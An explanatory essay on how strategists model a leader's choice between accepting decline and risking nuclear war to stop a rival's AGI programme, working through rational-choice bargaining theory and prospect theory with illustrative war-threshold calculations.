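# How analyses of an AGI race assume leaders choose between strategic decline and nuclear war

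## What choice do these analyses put before a leader, and why does the model of the leader matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Several American companies are trying to build it, and some strategists expect the first country to have it to gain lasting power over all others. A government losing this race might believe that a nuclear-armed rival is close to an AGI that could subordinate its country. It would then have to choose between accepting decline and risking nuclear war by attacking the rival's AI programme while an attack might still work.

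Analysts who try to predict that decision disagree widely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless activity, but add that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, before letting the other gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that other estimates of the risk of preventive war vary widely. At the high end, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond AGI. Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, think preventive war much less likely. Analysts disagree partly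 because they have different expectations of AI and partly because they make different assumptions about the leaders who would order an attack, which most of them never describe.

### The terms of the choice

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI as AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall and colleagues define it as AI that can perform most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans, and they mention writers who think AGI has already arrived. Whether a system counts as AGI matters little to a frightened leader, who cares about what the rival can do with it.

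The feared outcome is that one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to get its way against all others and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the military side of this advantage as the ability to neutralise any adversary quickly, at little or no cost. Patell and Guest call the worst use of such power "trampling", meaning an attempt to undermine another country's survival. Building AGI would not automatically give a state this advantage because, as CNAS points out, the state would still have to convert the technology into wealth, power and influence, and it could fail to do so.

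A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an assault the attacker thinks is imminent. An attack on an AGI programme is normally preventive, since the rival's data centres pose no immediate threat. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), lists labs, chip foundries, data centres and power supplies among the possible targets, and cyberattack, sabotage, assassination and missile strikes among the means. These carry very different risks. A state might hope to deny a small act of sabotage, but Mueller doubts that a few low-casualty strikes could cripple an AI sector as large as the American one. The choice is hardest when it involves attacks large enough to succeed, which are also the most likely to provoke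 nuclear retaliation.

The reply is possible because of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat this capability as the main basis of nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces.

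The rival's second-strike capability makes an attack dangerous now, but the rival's AGI might later take away the leader's own second-strike capability. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how that could happen: autonomous weapons might knock out nuclear forces and their command systems, and AI-based intelligence work might reveal the locations of warheads, missiles and submarines. A leader who expects to keep a working deterrent has much less reason to risk an attack.

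### A base case and the war threshold

Fixed numbers make the analyses easier to compare. In the base case, accepting the decline leads to subordination, which is worth −40 to the leader. An attack that stops the rival's programme without nuclear war preserves the present position, worth 0, while an attack that ends in nuclear war is worth −100. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates of anyone's actual preferences. They represent nuclear war as the worst outcome and subordination as bad, but somewhat closer to the present position than to nuclear war.

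Real leaders would doubt both of the base case's assumptions, that waiting makes subordination certain and that an attack is certain to stop the programme. Patell and Guest note that a rival of the United States might question whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether Washington would use it to trample anyone. The rival might also expect to catch up later. Rendall and colleagues think that eliminating a foreign AI programme might not be feasible. The base case also omits options besides attack and acceptance. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans win the race, use espionage to collect the results, and count on putting the technology to better use.

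The war threshold is the highest probability of nuclear war at which a given leader would still order a preventive attack. A leader with a threshold of 10 percent would attack if they estimated the risk at 5 percent, but not if they estimated it at 20 percent. The decision depends on the leader's estimate, which may be far from the true risk.

Leaders rarely put a number on such a risk, but President Kennedy reportedly did. Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that Kennedy estimated the probability of disaster in 1962 as "between 1 out of 3 and even". If he held that view when he ordered the blockade of Cuba, he accepted what he saw as at least a one-in-three risk of disaster to get Soviet missiles removed. The figure is a shaky measure of how much risk he would accept, because a blockade stops short of an attack and leaving the missiles in place had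 dangers of its own. Allison also got the figure second-hand, from a memoir by Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen.

### Four models of the decision

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that analysts use models they seldom state to explain what governments do, and that the model determines which facts they look for and what they accept as an answer. He applied three models to the American blockade in the Cuban missile crisis and got three different explanations. He compared the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen and cannot see who moves the pieces. The moves might come from a single player with a plan, which is the natural guess, from several semi-independent organisations that each move their own pieces by routine, or from several players who bargain over every turn.

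The choice of model affects predictions too. If a state weighs costs and benefits as one person would, it should surrender once the costs of fighting on exceed the benefits. In all five cases that Allison examined, the nation surrendered later than that. Five cases are few, and Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that the models need substantial reformulation, but the basic observation does not depend on the models' details. Four models cover most of what analysts assume about an AGI race.

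The **rational unitary state** model assumes that the state chooses as one person would and picks the option with the best expected result. In the base case, the values of the three outcomes then determine the war threshold. The leader's temperament, career and generals matter only through their effect on those values. This model is the default in strategic writing, and much of its appeal is that it needs the least information.

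**Prospect theory** is a descriptive theory from psychology in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weight probabilities unevenly. Two leaders could agree on every fact in the base case and still choose differently if one measures outcomes from the country's current position and the other from the leading position it had hoped to reach.

In the **organisational model**, state actions are largely the outputs of agencies that follow their own routines and interests. An intelligence service decides what to report about the rival's progress, and a military staff decides which strike plans exist. A leader may have a clear threshold for going to war but find that the available attack is not the one they had in mind when they set it. Allison treated organisational routines and bargaining among officials separately, but the model here includes both because both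 undercut the idea of a single chooser.

**Domestic politics and the individual leader.** Leaders consider their own hold on office, their rivals and their public when they choose, and they differ from one another. Subordination might be worth −40 to a country but far lower to a ruler who expects to lose power, or worse, as a result. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the 1962 deliberations, later said that if any of six of the fourteen people involved had been president, the world might have been blown up. If he was right, the risk of nuclear war depended on who was president, and an analysis that treats "the United States" as the decision-maker leaves that out.

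### Finding the model in an analysis

Since few analysts name their model, a reader has to infer it. Four questions do most of the work.

| Question | Rational unitary state | Prospect theory | Organisational model | Domestic politics and the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The state, as if it were one person | A leader or small group | Agencies and officials, each with part of the information and the means | A leader who must stay in office |
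| What do they want? | The best expected result for the country | To avoid losses more than to make gains | To protect their missions, budgets and independence | To keep power, alongside national goals |
| From what starting point do they count losses? | None; only the final outcomes matter | A reference point, such as the status quo or a hoped-for position | Existing plans and budgets | The leader's present hold on power |
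| Does what is ordered match what is done? | Yes | Usually assumed | Often not | Mostly, unless rivals block or dilute the order |

Patell and Guest claim that adversaries could see the risk of nuclear escalation as worth running to escape a threat to their sovereignty. This claim treats each adversary as a rational unitary state, or something close to it. The whole country makes the choice, and its goal is to survive as a sovereign state. The claim doesn't specify a starting point for counting losses, and it leaves no gap between deciding to attack and attacking.

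They argue that American intentions, by contrast, can swing because officials are replaced and because the same officials' aims can shift as dominance comes within reach. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. They therefore consider individual officials and voters in the United States but treat the adversary as a single actor. There may be good reasons for this, since the paper is about how Washington could reassure others. But a reader who wants to know whether Beijing would attack also needs to consider the individual people on the Chinese side.

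### Beliefs about the technology are a separate matter

Two analysts can share a model of the leader and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what AGI can do. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Fearon argues that it almost certainly could not. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons near the attacker's cities. A cold, calculating leader has a serious reason to consider an attack if Pimpale is right. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country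 that loses the race keeps its deterrent, and subordination is either unlikely or much milder than −40.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion by what each expert expects the technology to do. Some expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the rest, some expect humanity to lose control of it and perhaps die out, and some expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the balance of power. The scheme helps assign a value to losing the race, but it cannot settle what a leader would do about it, because two people who both expect dominance can still disagree about whether a president would start a war to prevent it.

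Beliefs about AGI do affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Predd, Chessen and Smith, reports on RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual processes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first-mover advantage will be overwhelming and lasting. The widely read scenarios *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* encourage that expectation. Real decision-makers may hold no settled view. For *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, the retired general Jack Shanahan described officials torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims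 that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

Leaders, however, act on beliefs that may be wrong. Mueller therefore argues, against any purely technical reassurance, that even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a leader who thinks it is about to do so has a motive to attack. Better evidence on submarine detection or missile defence would help decide between Fearon and Pimpale, but it would not show how much risk of nuclear war a leader who expects subordination will accept. The evidence on that comes from how leaders have behaved.

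Claims about engineering and claims about leaders often appear in the same paragraph. Fearon's case against a disarming strike is mostly about engineering. When he turns to leaders who believe that AGI has improved their odds, he guesses that few of them would find the political and military gains worth the risk. That guess, which may well be right, is a claim about leaders, and he notes that strategists have argued since the start of the nuclear age about how much to fear those who are unusually willing to take risks.

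## When would a rational unitary state risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AGI?

Fearon's guess that few leaders would find a disarming strike worth the risk assumes that leaders weigh gains against losses. Thirty years earlier, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why leaders who do that ever go to war. He showed that explaining a war requires explaining why the two governments didn't make a deal instead. The usual account of an AGI war, in which a state attacks because it sees itself falling behind, leaves this out.

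### Why calculating states should be able to avoid war

War destroys lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the fighting would eventually produce. In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100. They can agree on a split, or either can choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31 to fighting. A higher cost widens this range. If war cost each player $50, it would be worth nothing, and both would prefer any split that gave each of them something. Between nuclear powers, the range of deals better than war ought to be very wide.

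So an analyst has to show that a leader would rather attack than do nothing, and also explain why the two sides could not find a bargain. Fearon found three logically coherent explanations for that failure.

One is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. If both players in the example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies them both. Talking may not help, because a government may lose an advantage by proving it has one. A state that could track its rival's submarines, for instance, could hardly prove it without prompting the rival to hide them better. AI makes this harder because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

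Another possible explanation is that the stakes are indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon gave this less weight because states can usually pay each other, trade concessions on different issues or take turns.

The commitment problem is the explanation that bears most directly on AGI. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, so a declining state may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's version, both governments understand each other perfectly and want to avoid the costs of war. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and it can have this fear even if it believes the rival has no aggressive plans.

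### How large and how fast the shift must be

A decline in power does not by itself make bargaining fail, since the rising state can offer to compensate the declining one. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when no offer is good enough. Two states divide a stream of benefits. Either can fight at any time to lock in an expected share of the stream, but fighting destroys part of it. The weaker state expects to become stronger, and to avoid an attack today, it must offer its rival at least what the rival could get by fighting.

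The rising state can offer the declining state everything at stake this year and promise it a share in later years. But the declining state can believe that promise only up to a point, because once the rising state is stronger, it will refuse to accept less than it could then win by force. If the best believable offer is worth less than what the declining state can seize today, the declining state attacks. This can happen even when both sides have full information, and both would prefer a deal that someone could enforce.

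Powell's condition for this breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting, B is the total value of the stream, and δ measures how much the states care about the next period compared with this one. The left side is the shift in power over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could get by force. Speed matters as much as size, since a rising state can pay for a slow shift in instalments and cannot do so for a sudden one.

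When the states are patient, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the stakes that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points before an attack makes sense. If two states are evenly matched and AGI would make one of them certain to win, the other has a reason to attack only if it expects fighting to destroy less than a third of the stakes. If it expects fighting to destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough to make an attack worthwhile.

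That nearly rules out an attack that is certain to lead to nuclear war. But striking a rival's data centres carries only a chance of nuclear war, and this calculation treats a 10 percent chance of losing everything as equal to a certain loss of one tenth.

Shifts of the necessary size are rare in ordinary economic life, and Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. AGI is worrying because many specialists expect it to bring something similar. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half saw at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But that forecast is about progress in general, and a rival that shared in the acceleration, or lagged by only a few months, might see no great shift against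 it.

Powell also cut Fearon's list of explanations from three to two by treating indivisibility as a commitment problem. Even when two states cannot divide a prize, they could hold a lottery for it, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. They don't because the loser would not abide by the result. Similarly, only one state can dominate through AGI, but the more basic problem is that nothing would hold the winner to a promise to share the benefits, or the loser to a promise not to interfere.

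He also doubted that better information always makes war less likely. Britain became more willing to fight during 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Inspections of a rival's AI labs could similarly make an attack more likely if they confirmed a nervous government's fears, though they could calm it if they found little.

A rising state can make itself less frightening. Fearon noted that it may want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, as European powers once did when they let their rivals take compensating territory. Promises alone are weaker because of what Patell and Guest call a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that would deter a government from breaking its word today may look trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the leading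 state to threaten another country's survival.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection applies here because a strike that destroys data centres still leaves the rival with its engineers, its research and a new reason to hurry. Unless the attacker can repeat the strike or impose a settlement, it may face the same choice again in a few years.

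### Which declining states attack

Fearon and Powell explain how a power shift can lead to war but say less about which states are likely to act on it. Copeland (2000), in *The Origins of Major War*, argued that the danger comes from a great power that is militarily dominant but declining. A rising state has good reason to wait, since it will be able to get what it wants more easily later. Major war becomes more likely as the dominant state comes to see its decline as deep and inevitable.

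The number of great powers also matters. Copeland expected a declining state to start a major war among several great powers only if it had a marked military lead, because it might have to fight the others. If there are only two, it may attack when it is equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is weaker.

On Copeland's theory, the United States would be most likely to attack if it saw China overtaking it in AI. China would be less likely to attack while it trails, unless the two countries are so much stronger than all others that his two-power case applies. The theory rests largely on wars fought before nuclear weapons existed, when a state with a superior army could hope to win with bearable losses. Conventional superiority is much less useful against a rival with a secure second-strike capability.

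Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, tied the strength of a state's motive for preventive war to four expectations: how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win now at an acceptable cost. The last expectation explains why weak states seldom attack stronger ones, however much they fear the future. Levy also listed factors outside the unitary model, including the leader's attitude to risk, the military's political influence, and how secure the government is at home.

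Levy, in the later commentary *Preventive War*, could think of no case in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself to cause a war. According to the commentary, a leader considering a limited strike against a rival about to cross some threshold of power, such as acquiring nuclear weapons, has to estimate how likely and how harmful a response would be, whether the strike will work, and how soon the rival could rebuild. A leader considering an attack on an AGI programme would have to estimate almost the same things.

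### Working the base case

In the base case, subordination is worth −40, the present position 0 and nuclear war −100. Suppose first that waiting is certain to end in subordination, and that an attack leads to nuclear war with probability p and otherwise stops the rival's programme, preserving the present position. Attacking is then worth −100p and waiting is worth −40, so the state attacks when p is below 0.40.

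The figure of 0.40 is just the assumed values in another form. Placing subordination at −40 on this scale means assuming that the leader would be indifferent between certain subordination and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of nuclear war and a 60 percent chance of keeping the present position. The −40 therefore already includes the leader's general attitude toward risk.

A more realistic calculation needs three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it, s the chance that the attack succeeds without nuclear war, and n the chance that it brings nuclear war. With the remaining probability, 1 − s − n, the attack fails without nuclear war and the original danger remains. Then:

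Value of waiting = −40q

Value of attacking = −100n − 40q(1 − s − n)

Attacking is better when

−100n − 40q(1 − s − n) > −40q

Multiplying out the bracket and cancelling −40q on both sides leaves 40qs > n(100 − 40q), so the state attacks when

n < 40qs / (100 − 40q)

The top of the fraction is the danger the leader faces, 40q, multiplied by the chance that the attack removes it. The bottom is how much worse nuclear war would be than living with that danger.

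With q at 0.5 and s at 0.4, the numerator is 8 and the denominator is 80, so the war threshold is 0.10. At that risk of war, attacking and waiting are both worth −20. Doubt about the danger halves the threshold from 0.40 to 0.20 if q drops to 0.5 while the attack still works unless it brings war. Doubt about the attack then halves it again to 0.10. The one-in-three risk of disaster that Kennedy reportedly saw in 1962 would be far too high for this leader.

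A government with a q of 0.5 is already worried, because q combines the three doubts that Patell and Guest raise, about feasibility, progress and intent. A leader who is 80 percent sure of each point, given the ones before it, has a q of about 0.51. A leader who is 50 percent sure of each has a q of 0.125.

### What moves the threshold

| The leader's view | Value of subordination | q | s | War threshold |
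|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline is certain, and the attack works unless it brings war | −40 | 1 | 1 − n | 0.40 |
| Both are in doubt | −40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| A decisive advantage is unlikely | −40 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| The attack will probably fail | −40 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Subordination would be mild | −10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Subordination would be nearly as bad as nuclear war | −80 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
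| Subordination would be just as bad as nuclear war | −100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

How bad a leader considers subordination relative to nuclear war has the largest effect, and it is also the hardest input to check. At the middling odds in the second row, a leader who regards nuclear war as 25 times as bad as subordination, instead of two and a half times, has a threshold below 1 percent. A leader who puts subordination at −150, and so prefers nuclear war to it, attacks at those odds even if every failed attack leads to nuclear war. A ruler who equates subordination with the end of the nation could hold this view.

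The more strongly a leader believes that AGI would give a rival a decisive advantage, the higher q is. Fearon's later argument that nuclear forces could survive a rival's AGI implies a very low q, so a leader who accepts it should run almost no risk of nuclear war. Partial reassurance also lowers the threshold. If a guarantee halves q from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.10 to about 0.04, and an attack that carries a 7 percent risk of nuclear war is no longer worthwhile.

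The chance of success matters only relative to the chance of nuclear war. If q is 0.5, the leader attacks only if success is more than four times as likely as nuclear war. If q is 1, success need only be one and a half times as likely. The same leader might therefore choose a small attack and reject a large one. With q at 0.5, the leader would choose sabotage that has a 10 percent chance of working and a 1 percent chance of causing nuclear war. A missile campaign with a 60 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing nuclear war is six times as likely to stop the programme, but the leader would reject it because success is only twice as likely as nuclear war.

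Two of the formula's simplifications bias the threshold in opposite directions. The formula treats success as permanent. If the rival can rebuild in three years, success is worth less than a return to the present position, and the threshold should be lower. The formula also treats waiting as free of nuclear risk, although Levy stresses in a commentary that inaction is a gamble too. If waiting carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war and the other numbers stayed the same, waiting would be worth −28 instead of −20, and the threshold would rise from 0.10 to about 0.16.

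### Why rationality predicts neither war nor peace

Every leader in the table is equally rational. Rationality here requires only that a leader's choice follow from the leader's values and beliefs, whatever those are, so it cannot determine on its own whether a leader would risk nuclear war over AGI. An analyst who says no rational leader would do so has assumed a low q, a poor chance of success or a very bad view of nuclear war. One who says any rational leader would fight before accepting subordination has assumed the reverse. Either set of assumptions may be right.

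Even if the numbers show that a leader prefers attacking to waiting, bargaining could still prevent war. A rational rising state would rather make concessions than be attacked, so war also requires that no credible concession be large enough to avert the attack. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, an analyst who knew every value in the formula could still say only that war had become more likely.

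### Is a state enough like a person?

The main objection is that a state does not have one set of preferences to put into the formula. A cabinet of three reasonable people can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose that, from best to worst, the first minister ranks the options as attack, sabotage, acceptance, the second as sabotage, acceptance, attack, and the third as acceptance, attack, sabotage. A majority then prefers attack to sabotage, sabotage to acceptance, and acceptance to attack. The cabinet's decision depends on which pair of options it votes on last, and no single value for subordination represents its preferences.

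Those who choose war may also not be the ones who suffer from it. In Powell's model, a faction in power starts a war that a unitary state would avoid. Victory improves the faction's chances of staying in office, and it prefers a large share of what the war leaves to a small share of what peace would preserve. Fearon thought such mechanisms were very important in practice.

Defenders of the unitary state usually reply that the assumption is a simplification and should be judged by its predictions, which can be accurate even though it leaves out detail. Fearon made a more modest defence, treating the rational unitary state as an ideal case that analysts need to understand before they can tell how much irrationality or domestic politics adds to an explanation of war.

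The rational-state model's predictions have a mixed record. If leaders often misjudged their chances in war because of private information about military strength, they should raise their estimate of a rival's strength when it refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case of this happening in any international crisis, though he found that leaders very often revise their view of a rival's resolve. He took the lack of cases as a sign that limits on human reasoning might explain such misjudgements better than private information does.

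The model's firmest predictions about an AGI race are comparative. Preventive attacks should be more common when decline looks steep and permanent, and rarer when the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. To predict what a particular government will do, analysts need values for q, s and n, and for how bad that government thinks subordination would be. Unless they set those values before the government decides, they can always find a set that makes its decision look rational.

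## What changes if leaders judge outcomes as gains and losses?

A rational unitary state cares only about where it ends up. Subordination at −40 is equally bad for a government that led the world last year and one that never expected to lead. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky presented evidence that people do not choose this way. They asked one group to imagine they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds and could now take another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. Of this group, 84 percent took the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 pounds and then had to choose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 percent gambled. Yet both groups faced the same choice, between a certain 1,500 pounds and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000.

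If leaders think like these respondents, the war threshold depends partly on what they compare subordination with.

### How the theory works

Prospect theory divides a decision into two steps. People first simplify the choice, which includes setting a reference point for counting gains and losses. They then evaluate the options, and three regularities shape how they do so.

**Loss aversion** means that people give a loss more weight than a gain of equal size. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked people how much they would need to be able to win to accept a bet with equal chances of winning that amount and losing $100. The median answer was $202.

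**Diminishing sensitivity** means that each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before. The difference between losing 100 and losing 200 feels larger than the difference between losing 1,100 and losing 1,200. A larger loss therefore adds relatively little pain for someone who already expects a large one, so they are readier to gamble on avoiding any loss. In the 1979 experiments, 92 percent of respondents preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the average loss from the gamble is larger.

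**Probability weighting** is the tendency to give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this with a forced game of Russian roulette in which the player can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people would pay far more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, though each purchase cuts the chance of death by one sixth. People give extra weight to certainty, which makes a certain loss especially unattractive.

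Loss aversion by itself makes people cautious, because it leads them to refuse gambles that could leave them worse off than they are now. It is easy to confuse with taking risks to avoid a loss, which in the loss experiments comes from diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting.

Tversky and Kahneman put the theory into formulas in 1992. The felt value of an outcome x, measured from the reference point, is

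v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, and the 2.25 is loss aversion. The weight that a person gives to a probability p is

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61) for gains

w⁻(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69) for losses

Under the second of these, a 5 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.11, a 50 percent chance about 0.45 and a 90 percent chance about 0.77.

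The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose among gambles over a few hundred dollars at most. The pattern is more robust than the small sample suggests. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all of it, avoiding risk when gains were likely or losses unlikely, and taking risks when gains were unlikely or losses likely. Tversky and Kahneman also cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session and still greatly overweighted small chances of winning. But no experiment has involved stakes comparable to nuclear war.

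### Reworking the base case

In the simplest version of the base case, waiting makes subordination certain, and an attack stops the rival's programme unless it brings nuclear war. The expected-value threshold was 0.40. If the leader measures outcomes from the country's present position, subordination is a loss of 40, nuclear war is a loss of 100, and a successful attack changes nothing.

Felt value of waiting = −2.25 × 40^0.88 = −57.8

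Felt value of nuclear war = −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5

The leader attacks when w⁻(p) × 129.5 is less than 57.8, so w⁻(p) must be below 0.446. This weight corresponds to a probability of about 49 percent. A leader who follows prospect theory would therefore accept a higher risk of nuclear war than an expected-value leader, whose limit is 40 percent.

Loss aversion contributes nothing to the increase. Every outcome other than success is a loss, so the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. A coefficient of 1 or 10 would give the same threshold of 0.49. Diminishing sensitivity alone would raise the threshold to 0.45, and probability weighting alone would raise it to 0.41. Together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects because the weighting curve is flat in the middle, so a slightly higher acceptable weight corresponds to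 a much higher probability.

Now suppose the leader has already accepted subordination as normal. Waiting is then worth 0, stopping the rival is a gain of 40, and nuclear war is a loss of 60.

Felt value of success = 40^0.88 = 25.7

Felt value of nuclear war = −2.25 × 60^0.88 = −82.6

The leader attacks when w⁺(1 − p) × 25.7 exceeds w⁻(p) × 82.6, where p is the risk of war. At a 14 percent risk the two sides are almost equal, at 17.1 and 17.2, so the leader attacks only if the risk is below about 14 percent. Without loss aversion, the threshold would be 34 percent. The difference is this large because the gamble mixes a gain with a loss.

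Intermediate reference points, and more ambitious ones, can be worked out in the same way.

| The leader counts from | Waiting | Success | Nuclear war | War threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hoped-for lead, 20 above the present position | −60 | −20 | −120 | 0.45 |
| The present position | −40 | 0 | −100 | 0.49 |
| A point halfway to subordination | −20 | +20 | −80 | 0.35 |
| Subordination, already accepted | 0 | +40 | −60 | 0.14 |

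The expected-value threshold is 0.40 in every row. A leader who had hoped for supremacy takes slightly less risk than one who only wants to keep the present position, because success would still leave the ambitious leader short of that goal. Accepting second place has a much larger effect, making a leader take far less risk.

### When the theory predicts caution

Writers who use prospect theory to explain why leaders gamble usually assume a large, certain loss. If the loss is small or merely possible, the same formulas can predict more caution than an expected-value calculation would. In every row of the next table, the leader measures gains and losses from the present position. The attack succeeds unless it leads to nuclear war, except in the fourth row.

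| What the leader expects from waiting | Expected-value threshold | Prospect-theory threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Certain subordination (−40) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| A 90 percent chance of subordination | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| An even chance of subordination | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| An even chance, and an attack with a 40 percent chance of success | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| A certain loss of 80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| A certain loss of 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
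| A certain loss of 2 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The changeover comes at a sure loss of about 25. Below that, the leader accepts the modest loss to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, much as people do when they buy insurance. Someone who thinks losing the AGI race would only modestly reduce a country's trade and prestige should therefore expect war to be less likely under prospect theory.

The second row may matter more in practice. A 10 percent chance that subordination never comes lowers the expected-value threshold only from 0.40 to 0.36, but it lowers the prospect-theory threshold from 0.49 to 0.33. The second drop is larger because waiting is no longer a certain loss, and the leader gives the small chance of avoiding that loss more weight than its probability justifies. If this is right, a rival that boasts that its victory is inevitable takes a serious risk, and even a slim prospect of catching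 up would considerably calm the leader who is behind.

The fourth row is the middle case from the expected-value calculation, in which both the danger and the success of an attack are uncertain. This case has more than one bad outcome. For each one, the 1992 version of the theory weights the probability of doing at least that badly, then subtracts the weighted probability of doing worse. At a 3.7 percent risk of nuclear war, attacking and waiting both have a felt value of about −26, so the threshold is just under 0.04. Most real decisions about an AGI programme would look more like this row than the first. The usual claim that a declining power gambles depends heavily on the decline seeming certain.

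The lowest thresholds in the table are the least reliable. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fits well between 5 and 95 percent, but they warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. The formula implies that a leader would treat a 1 percent risk of nuclear war as if it were about 4 percent. But a leader might instead ignore that risk and approve a covert sabotage operation. The theory does not predict which will happen, and the risk of nuclear war from small acts of sabotage falls in this range.

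The formulas may also be unreliable for a loss as large as nuclear war. Kahneman and Tversky expected diminishing sensitivity to fail when the larger loss is intolerable. If nuclear war felt twice as bad as the curve implies, the threshold when decline is certain would be about 0.16 instead of 0.49.

O'Neill (1998) raised a deeper objection in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, pointing out that calling someone risk-seeking requires a measure of the stakes that is independent of the person's preferences, as dollars are. Territory and unemployment rates have such a measure, but most of what governments fight over does not. The way outcomes are described can also change whether someone appears risk-seeking or risk-averse. In O'Neill's example, an investor looks risk-seeking if the outcomes are described as interest rates, but risk-averse if they are described as the sums of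 money those same rates produce.

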